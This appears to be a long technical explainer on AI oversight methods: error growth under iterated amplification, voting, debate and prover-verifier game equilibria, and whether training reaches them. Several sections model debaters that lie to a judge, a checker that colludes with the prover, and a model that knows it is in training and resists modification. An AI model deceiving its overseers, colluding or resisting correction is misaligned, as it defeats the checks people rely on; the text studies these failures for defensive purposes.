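A question has depth 0 if H answers it correctly without help. It has depth at most k + 1 if H splits it into subquestions of depth at most k, and correct subanswers lead H to the correct answer. Let X₀ be a model that has learned to copy H's unaided answers, and let X_k be the model after k cycles of amplification and retraining. If every model perfectly copies the answers it is trained on, X_d answers every question of depth at most d correctly.

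The proof is by induction. X₀ is correct at depth 0. Suppose X_k is correct on every question up to depth k. When H faces a question of depth k + 1, all the subquestions have depth at most k, so X_k answers them correctly and H combines those answers into the correct answer to the original question. X_(k+1) copies this answer, and the same argument covers the shallower questions.

In the permutation task, the program can square or cube σ without help, so σ¹³ has depth 2 and σ⁶³ has depth 4. Four cycles are therefore enough for every power in the task. If each question has four subquestions, a tree of depth 10 has about a million final questions, but the model needs only ten cycles.

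The definition of depth assumes that H's method of splitting and combining is sound. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested one that isn't. They trained a small transformer on sums of numbers with 3 to 7 digits, then made training labels for longer sums by cutting the numbers into blocks, letting the model add the blocks and joining the results. For 1160 + 2245, the blocks give 33 and 105, which join to make 33105 instead of 3405. Both block sums are correct, so a more accurate model would still produce the wrong label. After eight rounds, accuracy on numbers of 8 to 23 digits averaged 33.5 per cent. When they left out sums with a carry between blocks, it averaged 93.7 per cent.

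People's questions can fail in the same way. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had a model split questions into subtasks and gave people the ones where its confidence was low. Human accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual search questions, but did not rise on detecting deception. This is probably because the subtasks covered what a conversation was about, not whether the AI in it was being deceptive, so even perfect answers to them would not have revealed deception. The samples were small, with 191 questions across eight datasets. Which tasks people can usefully split is still an open question, according to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026).

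### When each cycle adds errors

The following bound is an illustration derived from the definition of stability, not a published theorem. Let e(k) be X_k's highest probability of error on any question of depth at most k. Let δ be a newly trained model's highest probability of departing from the amplified answer on any question it should have learned. Suppose H's rule for combining subanswers is ρ-stable, as defined in the previous section.

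Each subanswer from X_k is wrong with probability at most e(k), so the amplified answer is wrong with probability at most ρ·e(k). The new model can be wrong only if the amplified answer is wrong or the model departs from it. Hence

e(k+1) ≤ ρ·e(k) + δ.

This bound assumes that the subquestions are fixed. If a later subquestion depends on an earlier answer, as in the permutation task, the bound still holds with ρ replaced by the number of subquestions.

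With ρ = 4 and e(0) = δ = 0.1 per cent, three cycles give:

| Cycle | Calculation (in per cent) | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 0.1 + 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 4 × 0.5 + 0.1 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 4 × 2.1 + 0.1 | 8.5% |

Of the 8.5 points, 6.4 come from X₀'s mistakes on the simplest questions and only 0.1 from the last round of training. Making the first model more accurate therefore lowers the bound most. A fourth cycle raises the bound to 34.1 per cent, and a fifth raises it above 100 per cent, where it no longer limits the error rate. To keep the bound at 1 per cent for questions of depth 10, e(0) and δ would each have to be about seven in a billion.

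The bound is not especially pessimistic. A rule that requires four subclaims to be true has ρ = 4, and its tree has 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85 answers, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of going wrong. If these errors were independent, the final answer would be wrong 8.2 per cent of the time.

A better rule for combining answers cannot make the bound shrink. As in the previous section, the subanswers may all be wrong together, so ρ is at least 1 whenever wrong subanswers can overturn the result. Even with ρ = 1, the bound grows by δ in every cycle. Reducing errors requires adding something to the procedure.

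### What a single round of training can guarantee

Shin and colleagues prove bounds for one round that also don't require independent errors. In their example, each label depends on ten parts, each correct 90 per cent of the time, and an error in any part makes the label wrong. The share of correct labels is 90 per cent if the parts all err on the same questions, but zero if they all err on different ones.

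Their bound for the retrained model is weaker than the recursion above. It limits the model's error to twice the label error, plus terms for limited data and imperfect optimisation. The factor of two arises because training does not reveal which labels are wrong. A perfectly correct model would disagree with every wrong label, but a model that repeats the wrong labels and disagrees with equally many correct ones would fit the labels just as well. If the two extra terms totalled 0.1 per cent and the bound held for every question, applying it over three cycles with ρ = 4 would give 58.5 per cent instead of 8.5. Getting the lower figure requires showing that the model closely matches its labels.

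In their experiments, final accuracy depended heavily on the starting model. In one task, a model finds routes through a chain of rooms. Its training labels for longer chains come from joining its routes through single rooms. After twelve rounds, a model that began by solving 99.4 per cent of single rooms averaged 80.9 per cent on chains of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that began at 79.9 per cent averaged 19.4 per cent. If room errors were independent and nothing else went wrong, the averages would be about 96 and 25 per cent. Imitation errors probably explain much of the shortfall.

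The recursion also needs δ to hold for every question, but training controls only an average. Shin and colleagues trained a model to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. They made labels by joining two strings and taking the longer of their longest runs, so the label was wrong whenever an even longer run crossed the join. The model averaged over 97 per cent on long strings, but its accuracy fell almost to zero when the crossing run was three symbols longer than any run in the two parts. Discarding the wrong labels did not help, because it left no examples of such runs.

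Errors do not always grow as fast as the worst case allows. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) studies models that reason in several steps without retraining between them. Its bound contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the number of steps, but in trained transformers this factor shrank from step to step. It would take measurements to know whether something similar happens across cycles of amplification.

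### Repetition and voting

Engineers often make a system reliable by repeating its unreliable parts. Suppose H puts each yes-or-no subquestion to three copies of X and takes the majority answer. If the copies err independently with probability e, the majority is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³. The recursion becomes

e(k+1) ≤ ρ(3e(k)² − 2e(k)³) + δ.

With the same numbers as before, the bound stays close to 0.101 per cent however many cycles follow. This works only if the initial errors are small enough, and for ρ = 4 the bound grows if e(0) is above roughly 9 per cent. Results showing that repetition works below a certain error rate are called threshold theorems, and UK AISI lists finding them for natural-language arguments as an open problem.

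Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how far voting can go when its conditions hold. Their system solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle that takes over a million moves. Each call to a language model made one move, and the system kept sampling until one answer led every other by k votes. If the correct answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

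1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.99 and no voting, a run would usually fail within a few hundred moves. With k = 3, about a third of million-move runs would contain no error, and with k = 4, about 99 per cent would contain none. The experiment did not involve retraining, and the system was told in advance how to divide the task into moves.

The formula also shows that voting does harm when a wrong answer is more likely than the correct one. If the model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6, the correct one wins the vote 16 per cent of the time with k = 4 and less than 2 per cent of the time with k = 10. Meyerson and colleagues discard answers with warning signs such as a faulty format, partly because several samples may go wrong for the same reason.

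*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves an error bound that holds even when each step depends on everything before it. The bound requires that at least one sampled proposal is good and that the model choosing between proposals does better than chance. If that model is right 60 per cent of the time, repeating the comparison 231 times reduces the error to below 1 per cent. Repetition cannot help if no good proposal appears, or if the model tends to prefer the bad one.

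### Why correlated errors defeat voting

Copies of X have the same weights, so they share many of their mistakes. Suppose half of X's errors occur in every copy. Voting removes nearly all the others, which reduces the growth factor from 4 to about 2. The error is then about 1.5 per cent after three cycles and about 13 per cent after six. Voting stops the growth only if the shared fraction of errors is below 1/ρ, which is a quarter in this example.

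Retraining can also turn independent errors into shared ones. If a chance mistake ends up in the training labels and the next model learns it, every copy of that model will repeat it. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), whose method rewards a model for agreeing with itself, warns that without outside grounding "models can reinforce their own errors".

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, observed such a build-up of errors, which they call an error avalanche. Their models labelled harder problems without splitting them into easier ones. Retraining on these labels extended accurate answers from 16 digits to 100 for addition with digits written in reverse. For multiplication and mazes, it failed until they filtered the labels by discarding unusually short answers or taking a majority vote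 among independently trained models. Separate training makes errors less similar, but models trained on the same data may still make the same ones.

The same difficulty affects evidence about the world. Suppose each of three studies has a 5 per cent chance of being misleading. If the studies are independent, the chance that most of them are misleading is 0.7 per cent. If all three use the same dataset and are misleading only when it is faulty, the chance is still 5 per cent. UK AISI warns that an AI system may supply many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from one source. Asking more people may not solve this, because human biases are also correlated between judges and over time.

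Developers can measure shared errors on questions with known answers. If two models are each wrong on 1 per cent of 10,000 such questions, and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about one question. If both are wrong on 50, half of each model's errors are shared. This rate may not hold for harder questions, where nobody has the answers, or for evidence chosen by the model itself. UK AISI asks whether oversight protocols could also settle questions about independence. That would be circular if the same models, with the same blind spots, did the checking.

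Another remedy is a reward from outside the model. Shin and colleagues first trained a model on composed labels for a string-editing task, only 77 per cent of which were correct, and then rewarded it for correct final answers. It reached 19.2 per cent accuracy, while a model trained on rewards alone stayed at zero because it never produced a correct answer to learn from. The composed labels were useful despite their errors because a reliable reward followed, but the tasks that amplification is meant for have no such reward.

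### What an opponent adds

Voting works only if most copies are right, whereas a debate can succeed with a single correct objection. If nine out of ten copies make the same mistake, the majority is wrong, but the tenth copy can dispute the false subanswer and ask the judge to check it if it plays Bob. In amplification, no copy has the job of disputing the others' answers. Each copy answers its own subquestion, and H combines the answers but may not be able to tell whether they are true.

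The judge's verdict also adds information that does not come from the model. In amplification, X learns from H's decisions how to split questions and combine answers, but not which of its subanswers were wrong. In a debate, Bob earns a reward when the judge confirms an error, so training can teach him to look for mistakes that copies of the model tend to make.

Adding an opponent has a drawback, because players who want to win have a reason to mislead the judge. Christiano and colleagues see an advantage in amplification because every copy is trained only to solve the problem it receives, so H has no conflicting interests to manage. Bob may also be unable to help if he shares the mistake or cannot find it. Barnes and Christiano consider obfuscated arguments a possible limit on both debate and amplification. They conclude that a large argument may be trustworthy only if a random search would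 find a flaw, or if it takes many flaws to overturn the result.

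## Choosing the equilibrium

Debate relies on an opponent to find mistakes, so theorists proving results about debate have to specify how that opponent picks its strategy, which they do by choosing an equilibrium concept. The theorems on debate use three such concepts, which differ in how much each player's strategy depends on the other's. Training may reach one kind of equilibrium without reaching another.

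### Dominant strategies, best replies and leaders

Let u(A, B) be Alice's payoff when she plays A and Bob plays B, and let Bob receive −u(A, B).

- A strategy A\* is dominant if u(A\*, B) ≥ u(A, B) for every alternative A and every B. Alice can then ignore what Bob does. In a dominant-strategy equilibrium, both players have such a strategy.
- A Nash equilibrium, defined in the first section, only requires A\* and B\* to be best replies to each other. In a zero-sum game, both are then minimax strategies, which secure the best payoff that each player can guarantee against any opponent.
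- In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player leads by committing to a strategy, and the other sees it and replies. If Alice leads, she chooses the A that maximises min_B u(A, B). Bob's part of the equilibrium is a rule that gives a best reply to every A she might have chosen.

In the approximate version of each concept, a player's choice may fall short of the best one by up to a tolerance α.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that going first is no disadvantage in a finite zero-sum game if the leader can commit to a mixed strategy. A leader who has to commit to a pure strategy may do much worse.

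### A lie in one of two parts

Suppose Alice's answer has two parts. She can tell the truth, lie in part 1 or lie in part 2, and Bob has time to check only one part. The table shows Alice's payoffs.

| | Bob checks part 1 | Bob checks part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice tells the truth | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Alice lies in part 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Alice lies in part 2 | +1 | −1 |

Let q be the probability that Bob checks part 1. A lie in part 1 earns Alice 1 − 2q on average, and a lie in part 2 earns her 2q − 1. Neither pays more than the truth if 1 − 2q ≤ 0.25 and 2q − 1 ≤ 0.25, which means

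0.375 ≤ q ≤ 0.625.

Telling the truth is Alice's only optimal strategy, and it guarantees her 0.25. If she lies with probability ℓ and Bob tosses a fair coin, she gets nothing on average when she lies, so her expected payoff is only 0.25(1 − ℓ). The Nash equilibria are therefore the strategy pairs in which Alice tells the truth and q is in this range.

However, telling the truth is not a dominant strategy for Alice. If Bob always checks part 1, she earns 1 by lying in part 2. When Bob leads, he therefore gives Alice an incentive to lie if he commits to checking one particular part, but not if he commits to choosing the part by coin toss.

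If Alice leads, she tells the truth, because Bob would catch any lie she had committed to. But once she tells the truth, Bob loses 0.25 whichever part he checks, so "always check part 1" is as good a reply as any. These two strategies can therefore be the outcome of a Stackelberg equilibrium, although they are not a Nash equilibrium. If a developer froze this Bob and kept training Alice, she could learn to lie in part 2. A proof that uses an Alice-leading equilibrium doesn't show that Alice will stay honest against a Bob who has stopped adapting.

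| Equilibrium | What training has to find | If the opponent later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant-strategy | one strategy for each player | each strategy is still a best reply |
| Nash (zero-sum) | two strategies that are best replies to each other | each strategy keeps its guaranteed payoff |
| Stackelberg | a leader's strategy and a follower that replies well to whatever the leader tries | the follower may have to learn a new reply |

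Approximate equilibria allow some lies. Suppose Alice lies 4 per cent of the time, splitting her lies equally between the two parts, and Bob tosses a fair coin. She earns 0.24, and always telling the truth would earn her only 0.01 more. Bob cannot gain by changing his strategy, so this is an equilibrium with a tolerance of 0.01.

The reward for truth also matters. If it were zero, Alice could lie every time, choosing at random which part to lie about, and this would also be a Nash equilibrium. Truth would still be optimal, but a proof that truthful equilibria exist would not rule out the dishonest one.

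### Why the prover leads in prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues need Alice to commit to her strategy first, because their proof constructs a good Bob by calling that strategy. Committing first is safe for an honest Alice because her guaranteed payoff holds against every Bob. Von Neumann's theorem does not remove Bob's dependence on Alice, because the proof covers only individual strategies for Alice, not random mixtures of them.

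Their equilibrium theorem has a small tolerance. Let ε be a target error, with the stability ρ and the number of levels d as before. Suppose that Alice can answer all the subclaims on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, and that her argument is stable on all but the same fraction. Then in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice leading and

α < ε/ρ^(d+1),

she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. For three levels of votes with 66 of 99 in favour, ρ⁴ is about 227. To guarantee 95 per cent accuracy, the tolerance has to be below 0.000044, and each of the two assumptions may fail on at most one question in about 23,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the equilibrium result is weaker than their main theorem, which needs Alice to know the subanswers only for completeness.

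They suggest judging whether training has succeeded from Alice's average payoff, which is low if she cannot find stable arguments that she can defend. This works only if Bob's strategy is close to a best reply, because a poorly trained Bob also lets a lying Alice earn a lot. This condition can be partly checked, because a good enough Bob can hold any Alice's payoff to 1/ρ^(d+1) plus a small tolerance. If she earns clearly more than that, Bob has not learned to reply well.

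### What dominant strategies add

In the later protocol, where Bob samples subclaims according to how much the result depends on them, each debate ends in a win or a loss. An honest Alice with a stable argument wins whatever Bob does, and no lie can do better than a guaranteed win, so honesty is her dominant strategy. Honesty isn't dominant in the checking game, because a lie that Bob misses gives her four times the payoff of telling the truth.

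For Bob, random sampling is only approximately dominant, and only if the players repeat the debate enough times. If he knew which of Alice's subclaims was false, he could go straight to it and win every time, but random sampling may catch her in a single debate with a probability of only ρ^(−d). With enough repetitions, sampling catches almost every lie, so no other strategy can do much better.

The effect on an approximate Nash equilibrium is easy to calculate. Suppose Alice gives false answers to a fraction p of questions. She could win every time by being honest, so at a tolerance of α she must already win at least 1 − α of the time, which leaves Bob at most α. By sampling as prescribed, Bob could win at least pρ^(−d). He can gain at most α by switching, and therefore

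p ≤ 2αρ^d.

In the example with 66 of 99 votes at three levels, ρ^d is 58.5, and a tolerance of 0.001 allows false answers to up to 11.7 per cent of questions. Running 268 debates per question, enough to catch 99 per cent of false answers, lowers this limit to about 0.2 per cent.

Li and colleagues also expect training to be much more stable with dominant strategies than with a Stackelberg equilibrium. This is plausible because neither player has to follow changes in the other's strategy, but they report no experiments on it. Dominance doesn't ensure that Alice receives a useful signal early in training, because if Bob never finds a lie, she wins whether or not she is honest.

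### When the judge is a player

Both debate protocols fix the judge's rule in advance. With a single prover, the judge may have to learn how to check, which makes it a player in the game. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies such a game. The prover always wants the verifier to answer "yes", and the verifier wants to answer correctly. The prover sends one message, and the verifier then states the probability that the answer is "yes". Each player's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the answer it wants.

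The aim is a verifier with perfect completeness and soundness. Anil and colleagues show that whether an equilibrium achieves this depends on the order of three events: the prover chooses its strategy, the verifier chooses its strategy, and both learn the question. There are eight possible orders, counting those in which the players choose simultaneously.

| Order | Does every equilibrium give a correct protocol? | What can go wrong |
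|---|---|---|
| The verifier chooses first, before it knows the question (two orders) | yes | nothing, if a perfect verifier is available |
| Both choose simultaneously, before they know the question | no, but every correct protocol is an equilibrium | the verifier ignores the prover |
| The prover chooses first, then the verifier, before they know the question | no | the prover sends uninformative messages |
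| The verifier knows the question before it chooses (four orders) | no | the verifier has a strategy that only works for this question |

The last row describes a modelling error that is easy to make. If the question is already fixed when the verifier picks its strategy, the verifier's best strategy is to always give the answer that happens to be correct for that question, so it doesn't learn to check anything.

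For the third row, suppose the input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and "yes" is correct for 1. If the prover reveals the input, the verifier answers "yes" with probability 1 when the input is 1 and probability 0 when it is 0, and the second case gives the prover an infinite loss. If the prover always sends the same message, the verifier's best strategy is to answer "yes" with probability 1/2, which gives the prover a loss of one bit. The prover therefore prefers to hide the input under logarithmic loss. It would be indifferent if its reward were the probability of "yes", because that averages 1/2 either way.

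Simultaneous choice avoids this problem but can leave the prover and verifier in a situation that neither can improve alone. If the verifier ignores all messages, the prover has no reason to send useful ones, and if the messages are useless, the verifier has no reason to read them.

The same paper also covers gradient descent on this one-bit task when the verifier adapts quickly. If the prover treats the current verifier as fixed at each step, training reaches the correct protocol. If the prover takes the verifier's response into account, its gradient has the opposite sign, and it learns to send only uninformative messages. So how the prover calculates its gradient can change which equilibrium training finds, even when the rewards stay the same.

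In 2021, Anil and colleagues ran experiments with very small networks. In one task, the verifier could see only part of a 10-by-10 image and had to determine the colour of a plus sign, with the prover telling it where to look. The researchers then froze the verifier and optimised the messages to fool it. At least 99 per cent of its "yes" answers were still correct, compared with none for a verifier trained with a prover that always cooperated. They reported the best of four runs, at the point in training where the verifier did best, so the result shows that training can find a good protocol but not that it usually does.

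### Neural interactive proofs

The correctness results of Anil and colleagues assume a perfect verifier that uses no randomness. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, point out that this limits the game to questions in NP. They allow the verifier to make mistakes and to ask the prover questions over several rounds. Let ε_c be the highest probability that the verifier rejects a true claim, and ε_s the highest probability that it accepts a false one, whatever the prover does. They call a protocol valid if

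ε_c + ε_s < 1.

This condition is weak, but repetition makes it useful. If ε_c is 0.4 and ε_s is 0.5, a true claim succeeds at least 60 per cent of the time and a false one at most 50 per cent. About 540 independent repetitions, with a pass mark of 55 per cent, would reduce both error rates to around 1 per cent.

If protocols are allowed to err, the equilibria of the 2021 game no longer correspond to the correct protocols. In a counterexample by Hammond and Adam-Day, the inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and "yes" is correct for the odd ones. In their protocol, the prover sends 0 when the input is 2, and the verifier accepts with probability 3/8. The prover could raise this to 5/8 by sending 2 instead, so the protocol isn't an equilibrium, but it is still valid because 5/8 is below 1. They also give an example meant to show that an equilibrium can be invalid, but it contains a mistake, because the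 prover has a better reply to the listed strategies than the one they assign to it.

The underlying problem is that the 2021 game uses average losses. Suppose 1 per cent of programs have a bug, and a protocol catches every bug but rejects each correct program 5 per cent of the time. Its average error is about 5 per cent. A verifier that accepts everything is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, so training to minimise average error would favour that verifier.

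Hammond and Adam-Day therefore define the losses using worst-case errors. The verifier minimises ε_c + ε_s, both measured against the current prover, and the prover minimises ε_c − ε_s. Their main theorem is that a pair of strategies is a valid protocol if and only if it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier leading. The verifier has to lead because soundness must hold against every prover, including one chosen with knowledge of the verifier's rule.

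The approximation can be loose. If the best possible protocol has worst-case errors that add up to 0.1, the theorem allows the prover to fall short of its best reply by as much as 0.9. An approximate equilibrium may therefore still have large errors, which repetition would have to reduce.

A worst-case loss is also hard to train on, because a sample of questions may not contain the worst one. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that a third player, an adversary, can replace the worst-case loss. The adversary picks one true and one false claim on which the verifier does badly. The verifier now commits first, then the prover, then the adversary. They assume that the adversary can produce any input with its correct label, which nobody can do for questions that people can't answer.

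In the first part of their experiments, small networks had to decide whether two graphs with about ten vertices each were the same up to relabelling. A verifier that could question one prover over several rounds learned to recognise almost all matching pairs. It could pick a vertex in one graph and ask for the corresponding vertex in the other. Protocols with a single message or two provers brought no improvement, because the verifier either couldn't ask this question or had more trouble learning to ask it.

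In the second part, GPT-4o was the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program met its specification. Half the programs contained an inserted bug, which changed a median of seven characters. After eight rounds of training, the protocols in which the verifier questions one or two provers were about 11 per cent more accurate than a verifier trained alone. Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test question ten times and counted the questions that the verifier got wrong every time. With most protocols, the verifier got far fewer questions wrong every time than the lone verifier did, and the protocol with two provers did best.

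Part of the 11 per cent probably came from a weak baseline, because the lone verifier had learned to reject too many programs. When the true label replaced some of the verifier's guesses during training, the lone verifier's average accuracy rose a lot, while that of the other protocols changed little. Using true labels also reduced persistent errors under every protocol, most of all under debate. These experiments do not test the theorem, because the training did not use the paper's more advanced methods for minimising worst-case losses or finding Stackelberg equilibria. Both models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones.

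### If thinking has a cost

All these theorems model a limited player as one that can use any strategy up to a certain size without penalty. The other models of bounded rationality that UK AISI asks about would change the equilibrium of the checking game.

Hammond and Adam-Day mention work by Halpern and Pass on games between Turing machines in which more complex strategies reduce a player's payoff. Suppose Bob can also choose not to check, and a check reduces his payoff by c. If Alice always told the truth, Bob would do best never to check, and she would then start to lie. In equilibrium, he checks a randomly chosen part 75 per cent of the time, and she lies with probability c. If c is 0.05, 5 per cent of her answers are false even though both players reason perfectly. Lowering c makes her lie less often, and so would a higher penalty for each lie Bob catches, since it makes checking more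 worthwhile for him.

Behavioural economists often assume that people are more likely to choose better options but sometimes choose worse ones. If Alice and Bob each pick an option with probability proportional to e^(payoff/0.1), Bob checks each part half the time and Alice tells the truth 86 per cent of the time. Nobody has worked out how either assumption would affect a full debate with many levels, where even rare wrong choices can add up.

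A model may also have goals other than maximizing reward. UK AISI raises the case of a model that knows it is in training and wants to avoid being modified. Its payoffs then differ from those assumed in the proof, so the theorem's conclusion no longer follows.

### Signs of the wrong equilibrium

Some of these problems are visible in a trained system, even when nobody knows the correct answers to the hard questions. The following observations are reasons for suspicion:

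- The verifier performs just as well when a random prover replaces the trained one. It has probably learned to ignore the messages, as in the simultaneous game. Hammond and Adam-Day used a random prover as a baseline for this reason.
- The prover's messages are almost the same for true and false claims, and the verifier's probabilities stay close to the overall share of true claims. The prover may have learned that hiding information pays. A verifier that rejects nearly everything gives the prover equally little reason to be informative.
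- The verifier is accurate during training but not against a new prover, or against the old one after further training. Anil and colleagues warn that it may have learned to spot a "tell", such as a habit of wording that happens to accompany false claims. They recommend freezing the verifier and giving the prover far more resources.
- Alice gains a lot from further training while Bob stays fixed. Bob's current strategy is then not a minimax strategy, although it may be a reasonable reply to the Alice he was trained against.
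- Bob rarely objects to false claims that the developers planted and that he can refute when asked separately. He may be colluding with Alice.

Zero-sum payoffs may not prevent collusion when one model plays both roles, which is how developers often train. In the checking game, a separate Bob who deliberately checks the wrong part lowers his payoff from −0.25 to −1, so he would need a benefit of at least 0.75 from outside the game to collude. A model playing both roles has an average payoff of zero whether it tells the truth as Alice and checks at random as Bob (0.25 and −0.25) or lies as Alice and deliberately checks the wrong part as Bob (1 and −1). Only the separate reward for each role discourages it from colluding. UK AISI notes that AI systems may be able to make credible commitments by sharing their code or reasoning, which would make an agreement to collude easier to keep.

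## Showing that training reaches the equilibrium

Training usually starts with two debaters that play badly and changes them step by step. The training claim requires a proof that these steps end at or near the equilibrium. The standard proofs bound each player's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best fixed strategy in hindsight.

### From low regret to an equilibrium

Suppose Alice plays a₁, …, a_T against Bob's b₁, …, b_T, and Alice's payoff is u. Let Ā be the mixed strategy that picks one of Alice's T strategies at random, and let B̄ do the same for Bob's. The players' regrets are

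R_A = T · max_a u(a, B̄) − Σ u(a_t, b_t),

R_B = Σ u(a_t, b_t) − T · min_b u(Ā, b).

When these are added, the payoffs from the actual run cancel:

(R_A + R_B)/T = max_a u(a, B̄) − min_b u(Ā, b).

The right-hand side is the exploitability of average play, which is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best reply against the other's average strategy (Ā or B̄). It is zero exactly when Ā and B̄ form an equilibrium. If each player's average regret is at most 0.01, neither can gain more than 0.02 by leaving their average strategy.

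*The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) credits this result to Freund and Schapire (1999). The players can use any learning method that keeps their regret low. The game must be zero-sum, because the proof relies on the players' payoffs cancelling. In other games, low regret leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution over both players' moves from which neither gains by committing to a fixed strategy in advance.

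Hedge is one of the simplest algorithms with low regret. It gives every strategy a weight, and after each round it multiplies that weight by e^(η × payoff), using the payoff the strategy would have earned. It plays each strategy with probability proportional to its weight. With N strategies, payoffs between −1 and 1 and a well-chosen step size η, regret after T rounds is at most √(2T ln N), so average regret per round shrinks at the rate 1/√T.

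### The checking game, round by round

In the checking game from the previous section, Alice earns 0.25 for telling the truth, 1 for a lie that Bob misses and −1 for a lie that he catches. Suppose Bob starts by checking part 1, and the players take turns switching to a best reply.

| Who moves | Alice | Bob | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | lies in part 2 | checks part 1 | 1 |
| Bob | lies in part 2 | checks part 2 | −1 |
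| Alice | lies in part 1 | checks part 2 | 1 |
| Bob | lies in part 1 | checks part 1 | −1 |

Alice then goes back to lying in part 2, and the cycle repeats. She never tells the truth, because lying in the unchecked part always gives her a higher payoff. Her average payoff is zero, but she would have got 0.25 per round by always telling the truth. Her average regret stays at 0.25 and Bob's is zero, so the exploitability of average play also stays at 0.25.

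With Hedge, the two regret bounds sum to 2.66√T, so exploitability falls below 0.01 after about 71,000 rounds. If Alice lies with probability ℓ under her average strategy, exploitability is at least 0.25ℓ, so by then she has lied in at most 4 per cent of rounds.

This result concerns the averages. To see whether the last strategies also settle, let p be Alice's current probability of telling the truth and q Bob's probability of checking part 1, and define

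D = ln(1/p) + ½ ln(1/(4q(1 − q))).

D is zero only when Alice always tells the truth and Bob tosses a fair coin. With η = 0.1, D falls in every round by at least 0.0125 times the probability that Alice lies. This is because Alice's gains from Bob's imbalance equal Bob's losses, so those terms cancel and leave only the margin of 0.25 by which the truth beats a lie against a fair coin. This margin lowers D by 0.025 times the probability that Alice lies, and the error from taking finite steps offsets at most half of that decrease.

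If Alice starts with equal weights and Bob starts by checking part 1 in 90 per cent of rounds, D starts at ln 5, or 1.61. D cannot fall below zero, so Alice's expected number of lies is at most 1.61/0.0125, or 129, however long the run lasts. In this game the last strategies settle, and Alice ends up telling the truth.

### When the last strategies never settle

This outcome depends on the reward for truth. Without it, D would never fall. With very small steps, D would stay constant and the players, starting from the same point, would follow a closed loop. Bob's probability of checking part 1 would swing between 10 and 90 per cent, and Alice's probability of lying in part 2 between 5 and 75 per cent. Alice would tell the truth at most a third of the time. The players' average strategies would still approach an equilibrium, but a snapshot of their strategies at one moment could be very weak.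 Against a snapshot of Alice that lies in part 2 three-quarters of the time, Bob would win 0.69 per round by always checking part 2.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that such cycling is common for a family of learning rules that includes Hedge. When players learn in continuous time, in a zero-sum game with an equilibrium where every strategy has some probability of being played, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This remains true if the two players use different rules from the family or if their payoffs are rescaled. The theorem does not cover the original checking game, because Alice never lies at equilibrium.

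Protocol designers can therefore help training by making honesty strictly better than every lie when the opponent plays well. If the margin is only 0.01 instead of 0.25, the argument about D works only for η below about 0.01, so training has to take much smaller steps.

A guarantee about averages is of limited use to a developer who wants to deploy one network. To play Ā, the developer would have to store every version of Alice and draw one at random for each question. Averaging the weights of the stored networks instead can produce different behavior. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. It returns its input unchanged if both weights are 1 or both are −1, but averaging those two versions makes both weights zero, so the resulting network always returns zero. The developer could train a new network to imitate the mixture, but would then have to bound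 the imitation error.

Optimistic methods can make the last strategies settle without a margin. Let a be the probability that Alice lies in part 2 minus the probability that she lies in part 1, and let b be the probability that Bob checks part 1 minus the probability that he checks part 2. If the truth earns nothing, Alice's payoff is ab. Ordinary gradient steps change a by +ηb and b by −ηa. With η = 0.1, the players' distance from the balanced point a = b = 0 grows by 0.5 per cent per round until a or b reaches its limit. Optimistic players assume that their opponent's latest change will continue, so Alice replaces b_t in her step with 2b_t − b_(t−1), and Bob does the same with a. The distance then shrinks by 0.5 per cent per round, and only about 0.6 per cent of it remains after 1,000 rounds.

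Theorists have proved last-iterate convergence of this kind for zero-sum games in which the payoff is linear in each player's mixed strategy. But a and b are also zero in the dishonest equilibrium from the previous section, where Alice always lies and picks the part at random, so convergence alone doesn't make her honest.

### Why neural networks are harder

A debater's payoff is not linear in its network's weights, so these convergence theorems don't cover the training of two networks. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2021) studied the general problem, in which one player tries to minimise a smooth function and the other to maximise it, with no convexity assumption. They looked only for a point where neither player can gain much by a small change. Such points exist if "small" is defined suitably, but they proved that finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD problems always have a solution,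 but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding one. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a game that is not zero-sum is also PPAD-complete.

They also prove, without relying on any unproven assumption, that an algorithm that can only evaluate the function and its gradient needs a number of evaluations exponential in the dimension, the required precision or the constants that describe how smooth the function is. Gradient descent on a single smooth function needs only a polynomial number of steps to find a point where small changes barely help, so the difficulty comes from having an opponent and not just from the lack of convexity.

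The theorem is about the worst case, and its constraints tie the two players' variables together, whereas two debaters have separate weights. So it doesn't prove that training a debate is infeasible. No general theorem guarantees convergence for separate networks either, so a convergence proof will probably have to use a special property of debate. Even a local equilibrium wouldn't be enough for the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, which requires a global one.

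### When there are too many strategies to list

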